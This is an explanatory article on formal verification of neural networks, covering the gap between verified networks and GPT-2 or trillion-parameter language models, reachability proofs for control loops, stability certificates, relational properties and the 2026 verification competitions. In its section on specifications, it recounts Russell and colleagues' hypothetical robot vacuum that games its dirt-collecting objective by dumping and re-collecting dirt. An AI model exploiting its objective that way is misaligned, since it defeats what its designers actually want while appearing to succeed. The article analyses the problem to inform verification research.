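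Zhang and colleagues call the results sound, noting that their sampled estimate of the approximation error is always smaller than a guaranteed limit given by a formula. This doesn't establish soundness, because the true error could lie between the estimate and the limit. On their four-layer toy model, the guaranteed limit was 75 to 2,000 times as large as the estimate. If the gap is similar for GPT-2, a version of the method using only guaranteed limits would probably certify almost nothing.

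The result is still useful as a test, since attacks found no counterexample to any certified answer. Their first-block result, by contrast, uses only guaranteed bounds. At ε = 0.001, they proved that the largest weight stays on the same token in 70.2% of cases, close to the upper limit of 72.7%.

### What a ball of embeddings leaves out

A pixel in an image can change by 1/255, so a small box around the image contains many pictures that could really occur. But text is made of tokens from a fixed list, each with one fixed embedding, and the points between those embeddings don't correspond to any text.

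Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between embeddings in BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, 30 times an ε of 0.001, so a region with that ε around a sentence contains no other sentence. A proof for this region would cover an attacker who can change the embeddings directly, but not a user who changes a single word.

Making the region larger isn't a good solution. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. A region that large would include some other words, but nearly all of it would be points that no text produces. The verifier would have to prove the property for those points too, and a counterexample among them wouldn't show that any real text causes a problem.

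Synonym sets are more realistic. Ladner and Althoff describe enclosing the embeddings of each token's synonyms in the smallest convex region that contains them, but this region still includes points between words. Ataei's method can avoid those points by solving exactly over a list of allowed substitutions, though only for one attention head. Neither approach covers added sentences, reordered text or a switch to another language. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 different texts of 20 tokens.

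Language models are also often not robust to synonyms. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's most likely next token changed for 21% of the paraphrases, and no verifier can prove robustness in those cases. A different next token may be acceptable, but nobody has specified precisely which changes would be errors.

### The gap to a trillion parameters

Frontier models are far larger than anything that verifiers have handled. Mistral's Large 4, for example, has 1 trillion parameters (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

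| Network | Parameters | A trillion parameters is |
|---|---|---|
| Largest vision transformer in VNN-COMP | 76,000 | 13 million times as many |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | 8,000 times as many |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 7,000 times as many |

Of these three, GPT-2 has no sound proof that covers the whole model. The factor of 7,000 also understates the gap, because VGGNet16 has no attention and some of its proofs cover changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers are the closer comparison, though parameter count predicts difficulty poorly in both cases.

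More GPUs would solve part of the problem. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take 2 TB, which fits on 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have divided a network's weights between GPUs during bound propagation, but this didn't reduce the memory used by the slopes.

For a network with m layers of n neurons, computing CROWN's bounds once takes roughly m·n times as much computation as running the network. With 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, that equals about a million runs, and n grows with the number of tokens. A large company could do this for a few important properties.

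But the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything, so the verifier would have to split. In the earlier example with copies of a toy network, each added copy tripled the number of parts, so a million times as much computing power would have allowed only 12 more copies. Splitting also works less well on attention, because a product stays nonlinear however small its ranges become. The 77 open properties on networks with at most 76,000 parameters suggest that this problem starts long before memory runs out.

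### The case for optimism

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a language model one block at a time. For each block, the verifier takes a box of inputs and computes a box guaranteed to contain the block's outputs. If every output box fits inside the next block's input box, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. The amount of computation would then grow in proportion to the number of blocks, and each block could run on its own GPU, so more hardware would help here.

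The boxes don't fit together yet. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, the input box was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest tightening the bounds with more computation, enlarging the next input box, or retraining the blocks. But enlarging one box makes the next block harder to verify, and boxes don't capture how the numbers inside them depend on each other. A factor of five is small compared with past improvements in this field. Ladner and Althoff also verified imitation networks for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2, so model size is less of a problem when a proof covers one layer.

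The methods are also still improving. Ataei's tighter bounds for attention appeared only in November 2026, and no one has yet built them into a verifier for whole models. Researchers now use AI for some of the work, as with Vibecheck. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write code and to formalize their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Retraining is probably the most promising of these options, because a developer can change the model when the verifier fails. Ladner and Althoff recommend designing language models with verification in mind. Training for provability made image classifiers much less accurate at larger values of ε. Ladner and Althoff retrained only the imitation networks, so their results don't show how much accuracy a language model would lose.

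## The 2015 hope of verifying learned behavior, set against the record

When Russell and colleagues set out their research priorities in 2015, a network with 26 nodes was still a challenge for a complete verifier. Their text grew out of a conference on the future of AI and became the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They used "verification" to mean any method that gives high confidence that a system meets a set of formal constraints, a slightly looser standard than proof.

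Their model was ordinary software. They pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, and wanted similar guarantees for the designs of AI systems. They also described what makes AI systems harder to verify:

- The system learns, so its designer needs confidence that it "will learn to satisfy its design criteria in realistic contexts".
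- It acts in an environment that the designer knows only in part.
- In the long term, it may modify or improve itself, possibly many times in a row.

They treated it as a separate problem, validity, whether a system that meets its formal requirements also does what people want.

A proof about a fixed, trained network is only part of the 2015 hope, and researchers have achieved that part. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 93.8% of the competition's regular instances. Network size is still a limit, since the tool left 77 properties open on transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, but within that limit such proofs are now routine. They show that training produced a network with a certain property, but not that training will do so next time, or that the network behaves well once its outputs start to affect its inputs.

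### Why errors grow in a control loop

A controller runs in a loop: its output changes the state of a car or an aircraft, and the new state becomes its next input. To prove that the car never gets too close to the one ahead, a verifier computes a set that contains every state the car can reach after one step, then uses that set as the input region for the next step, and repeats. Each set usually also includes some states the car can't reach, and the next step starts from those too.

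In a simple example, a system's state is a single number x that starts between −1 and 1. The controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The state halves at every step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero. If a verifier bounds x and u separately, it computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and therefore −1.5 to 1.5 for x + u. This range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten, so the controller appears to lose control of the state even though it brings it close to zero.

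A verifier that computes each step exactly can still lose information between steps. Suppose the reachable states form an upright square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier stores only an upright box around it. After one step, the box has to be √2 times as wide as the square. At the next step the verifier turns that box and draws a new one around it, so the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this wrapping error.

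### What verifiers can prove about control loops

The yearly ARCH-COMP event compares tools on problems of this kind without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports on four tools and 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The controllers are small. The one for cruise control has five layers of 20 neurons, and the one for docking has two layers of 256.

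CORA, which propagates sets through both the network and the physics, proved 14 of 23 instances, falsified seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balancing on a cart, covers under 3% of the volume of starting states that the benchmark specifies, because CORA's developers cut each of the four ranges to 40% of its length. On the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time".

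Training also affects verification time here. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

The benchmark VerticalCAS shows how much more a property of the loop can express. It is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbing or descending, and it consists of nine networks with 100 ReLUs each. The ACAS Xu rules in the first section only say which advice a network may give. For VerticalCAS, the property is that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending toward it. How hard the pilot then accelerates is uncertain, so CORA's developers tried both a middle value and the worst allowed value:

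| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | falsified |
| 25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

The network didn't necessarily cause the failures. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up at a third of g, the maximum in the model, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. No advice could have satisfied the property from that starting point.

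Akinwande and colleagues applied branch and bound to control loops. Their tool, CLIPPER, represents all the time steps as one long network, with a copy of the controller at each step. It puts linear bounds on the physics, so bound propagation can work backward through the whole loop and preserve the connections between steps. In the one-number example, the resulting bounds would account for the fact that the controller's output always cancels half of the state.

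If the bound is too loose, CLIPPER splits either a neuron or the range of a state. Unlike ordinary input splitting, it can split states in the middle of the run. On two benchmarks, with a budget of 96 parts, splitting both starting and intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

CLIPPER was tested on 12 instances from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP. It proved six of the eight properties that were true. No tool in the comparison could prove the other two, which involved a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. For cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds, while two older tools based on integer programming took 12 and 111 seconds.

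These results don't contradict CORA's proof for the quadrotor, because the two competitions used different models of the physics. CORA's proof is for continuous motion, while Akinwande and colleagues replaced that motion with a series of straight steps. The model of the physics, like the network, can change whether a property holds. In the 2026 event, CORA proved that a pendulum stays within its limits and that two controllers for an oscillating cart reach their goal, but Akinwande and colleagues list all three properties as false in the stepped version.

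### Proving stability from a single step

Some properties of a control loop have no time limit. A quadrotor should settle into a hover and stay there, and a verifier can't prove that by unrolling a finite number of steps.

A Lyapunov function V avoids the problem. It assigns each state a number that behaves like energy: it is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every possible step lowers V by enough, the system has to approach the target. The verifier then only needs to prove a property of one step:

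V(next state) < V(current state), for every state in the region except the target.

In the one-number system, V can be |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each step halves V, so the system settles at 0. The verifier has to check only one step, so errors don't build up.

The competition's stability benchmark works this way, using the 275-parameter network from the section on provable networks. That network contains the controller, the physics of a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and V. Each property covers a ring of states in which V lies between two values. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 properties, falsifying 12.

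A falsified property means that V fails to prove stability in that ring, but the quadrotor might still be stable there. The benchmark also replaces the real equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

Cersyve, the set of safety certificates for simulated controllers, uses a related idea. Its properties require that every state in a certified region is safe and that the system never leaves the region. They cover the whole state space, which has two to six dimensions. Verifiers solved all 12 instances in 2026. For small systems, they can therefore prove properties of behavior over unlimited time, if the model of the environment is correct.

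### Systems that keep learning

If a system continues to train after deployment, a proof covers only the weights it had at the time.

A proved property can still hold after a small update if the proof left some slack. The toy network's output is at most 2, and the property allows up to 2.5. Suppose an update changes each of the four first-layer weights by at most d. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so each weighted sum changes by at most 2d and the output by at most 4d. The property therefore still holds if d is at most 0.125. But repeated updates use up the slack, and each layer of a deep network can amplify the change, so the safe value of d can be tiny.

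Comparing the two versions directly is usually more precise. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method for comparing two networks with the same layout but different weights. The method sends the same inputs through both networks and tracks how much they differ at each layer. If the old network satisfied a limit with 0.5 to spare and the outputs differ by at most 0.3, the new network satisfies the limit too. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances that compared ACAS Xu networks with one another, but those networks have only 300 ReLUs each.

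Most work on reusing earlier proofs has a different aim. The clause reuse in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* made three tasks at most 1.9 times as fast: finding the largest safe distance around an input, verifying a region in pieces, and finding the smallest set of inputs that determines an answer. The clauses can't be carried over to a retrained network, because a combination of on/off choices that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines another form of reuse, introduced by Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues in 2022. If the values that reach some layer lie inside a set that an earlier proof covered, the verifier can skip the rest of the network, provided the later layers haven't changed.

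PyRAT checks most ACAS Xu properties in under three seconds, so a developer with a network this small could simply rerun all 186 checks after each update and keep the old version if any fails. That would be a sensible safeguard, but it checks only the result of learning, and Russell and colleagues wanted confidence that the learning process itself would produce acceptable results. The guarantees they found in learning theory were statistical, applied mostly to unrealistically simple settings, and needed too many samples to be useful. Neural network verifiers don't provide that confidence either, because they check a network only after its weights are fixed.

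Verifying systems that modify themselves is even further off. Russell and colleagues point out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable. A separate verifier that checks each new version avoids this difficulty, since it doesn't have to prove its own reliability. But it would still need a written property to check and a network small enough to handle, and a system that changes itself may soon become too large to verify and no longer fit the property.

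### Which properties people verify

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it proves. The table roughly sorts the 2026 regular-track benchmarks, based on their descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues. Its last three columns show α,β-CROWN's results.

| What the property says | Benchmarks | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small changes to the input values don't change the answer | 9 | 1,125 | 646 | 274 | 205 |
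| camera movement, image distortion or rewording doesn't change the answer | 3 | 1,252 | 575 | 676 | 1 |
| the output obeys a rule or an error limit for the task | 6 | 592 | 507 | 83 | 2 |
| a controlled system stays safe or settles down | 2 | 92 | 74 | 18 | 0 |
| synthetic or altered problems that test the verifiers | 4 | 312 | 180 | 131 | 1 |

Twelve of the 24 benchmarks, with 2,377 of the 3,373 instances (70%), test local robustness in the broad sense that the answer stays the same around a known example. Without the very large safeNLP benchmark, the share of instances is 57%. Both percentages are slightly too low because some aircraft-wear and ReluSplitter instances also test local robustness.

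Robustness properties are popular because anyone with a classifier and some labeled images can generate thousands of them automatically, while a rule for an aircraft or a power grid takes an expert to write. But robustness only requires the network to be consistent near an example, and doesn't specify what it should do elsewhere.

α,β-CROWN settled all but two of the 684 properties that describe a task or a controlled system. This is encouraging because such properties are closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the networks are often small or have few inputs, and their designers chose problems that fit the competition.

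### safeNLP, the nearest case to language

The largest benchmark, SafeNLP, uses two collections of text. One contains medical queries, and the other contains questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when a user asks, so a developer might want a guarantee that the chatbot recognizes the question however the user phrases it.

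Its designers turned each sentence into a property as follows:

1. They generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase the sentence.
2. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, supplied an embedding for each variant. In the benchmark an embedding is a list of 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box around all the variants' embeddings.
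4. The property is that a small classifier gives the correct label at every point in the box.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. In 2026, 662 of the 1,080 properties (61%) turned out to be false, even though the designers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside these boxes.

Neither a proof nor a counterexample fully settles how the system will treat real sentences. The verifier never analyzes Sentence-BERT, so even with a correct proof, a new phrasing could have an embedding outside the box. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. Such a filter could be useful, but its guarantee would cover only what happens after a language model has turned the sentence into numbers.

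### Properties of two runs at once

Some requirements can't be stated about one input at a time. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of a cruise controller that should respond similarly to similar situations everywhere, not just near a few examples. This is global robustness. For an input space Ω, it requires that

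‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ, for all x and x′ in Ω.

Both inputs can vary, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network. On the toy network with ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. How close a verifier gets depends on how it treats the copies:

| Method | Bound on the change in y |
|---|---|
| bound each copy separately | 2 |
| track the difference between the copies at each neuron | 0.4 |
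| also split on the sign of each difference | 0.2 |

Each copy's output lies between 0 and 2, so bounding the copies separately gives a useless answer. Tracking the differences between them works better because each weighted sum can change by at most 0.2 between the copies, and a ReLU never increases a change. The two changes therefore add up to at most 0.4.

Fukuda and colleagues then split the problem into cases by whether a difference is positive or negative. If both weighted sums rise from one copy to the other, y rises by at most the sum of the two changes, which is twice the change in x1 and so at most 0.2. If only one of them rises, y rises by at most 0.2, and if neither does, y can't rise.

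The method remains incomplete because the sign of a difference doesn't determine how much a ReLU's output changes. When a weighted sum rises by 0.2, the output may rise by anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on where the sum started. Fukuda and colleagues still report that splitting on differences solved more instances than splitting on individual neurons, on 817 problems including ACAS Xu and image classifiers.

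Classifiers need a different definition. Wherever a classifier switches from one label to another, two nearly identical inputs get different labels, so no useful classifier could satisfy a rule that nearby inputs must always get the same label. Athavale and colleagues therefore require two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network is confident about both. A system could pass uncertain cases to a person.

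TwoSafe handles networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The case studies include a network that recognizes a wearer's activity from sensors and one that sorts particles at CERN. The previous method had reached only 15 ReLUs. This is rapid progress, but tools for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons or more, so guarantees about all inputs are still limited to much smaller networks.

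Monotonicity, which also compares two runs, requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output. In one of the competition's database benchmarks, for example, a larger input must give a larger estimate. A new benchmark in 2026 had 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, and four tools falsified all 50. Each counterexample is a pair of inputs whose scores are in the wrong order, which may matter little if the scores are almost equal.

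Until recently, the competition's format made such properties awkward to write. The power-grid designers had to make the network calculate constraint violations because the format couldn't express sines and cosines. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also addresses a deeper problem. The first version of the format didn't define precisely what a property meant, and it relied on ONNX network files, whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. The new version specifies the minimum that any network format must define, and uses this to give each property an exact meaning. All the regular benchmarks in 2026 used the new format.

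### What a correct proof can leave out

A more expressive specification format doesn't help anyone decide what to specify. Russell and colleagues describe a verification theorem as a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behavior satisfies ψ". A system with such a proof can still fail in two ways.

The assumption φ may be false. The stability proofs assume that a small network describes how a quadrotor moves, and the safeNLP proofs assume that new phrasings fall inside the box. The verifier's output would not show if either assumption were wrong.

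The requirement ψ may also be a poor description of what people want. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible. It can collect a lot by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. They add that "it is not possible to verify the specification", because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

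Both problems apply to traditional software, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Learning makes them worse because people often train a network when they can't write down the rule they want. A complete property is hardest to state for the tasks where learning is most useful. For example, no one has defined the set of acceptable outputs for an assistant that answers any question, so even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters could check only a few narrow rules.

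### Component proofs in aviation

A proof about one component can still be useful as part of a larger argument. Russell and colleagues hoped that guarantees about components could combine into guarantees about a whole system. For example, an engineer can prove that a network's output stays within limits whenever its sensor readings are in a certain range. The proof doesn't establish that real readings stay in that range, so the engineer has to show this with tests and hardware specifications.

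Aviation is the best example so far. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Ladner and colleagues cite it in connection with a benchmark that Collins proposed for networks that estimate an aircraft part's remaining life. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. Collins writes that checking trained networks for correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that they have no unintended functions, which manufacturers must do to get approval.

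Besides the robustness and range properties, the benchmark includes properties that require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20%. The three networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, 17 of them with counterexamples.

The study shows that a regulator takes formal methods seriously as evidence, but it isn't a decision to certify a network. An applicant would need to do more than run a verifier, because someone would have to decide whether each of the 17 counterexamples is a defect in the network or the result of a requirement that was too strict. Engineers can make that judgment for a part with known physics and a few hundred sensor readings. The same approach could work for other narrow components, such as a filter or a controller, inside a system that is too large or too vaguely specified to verify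 as a whole.
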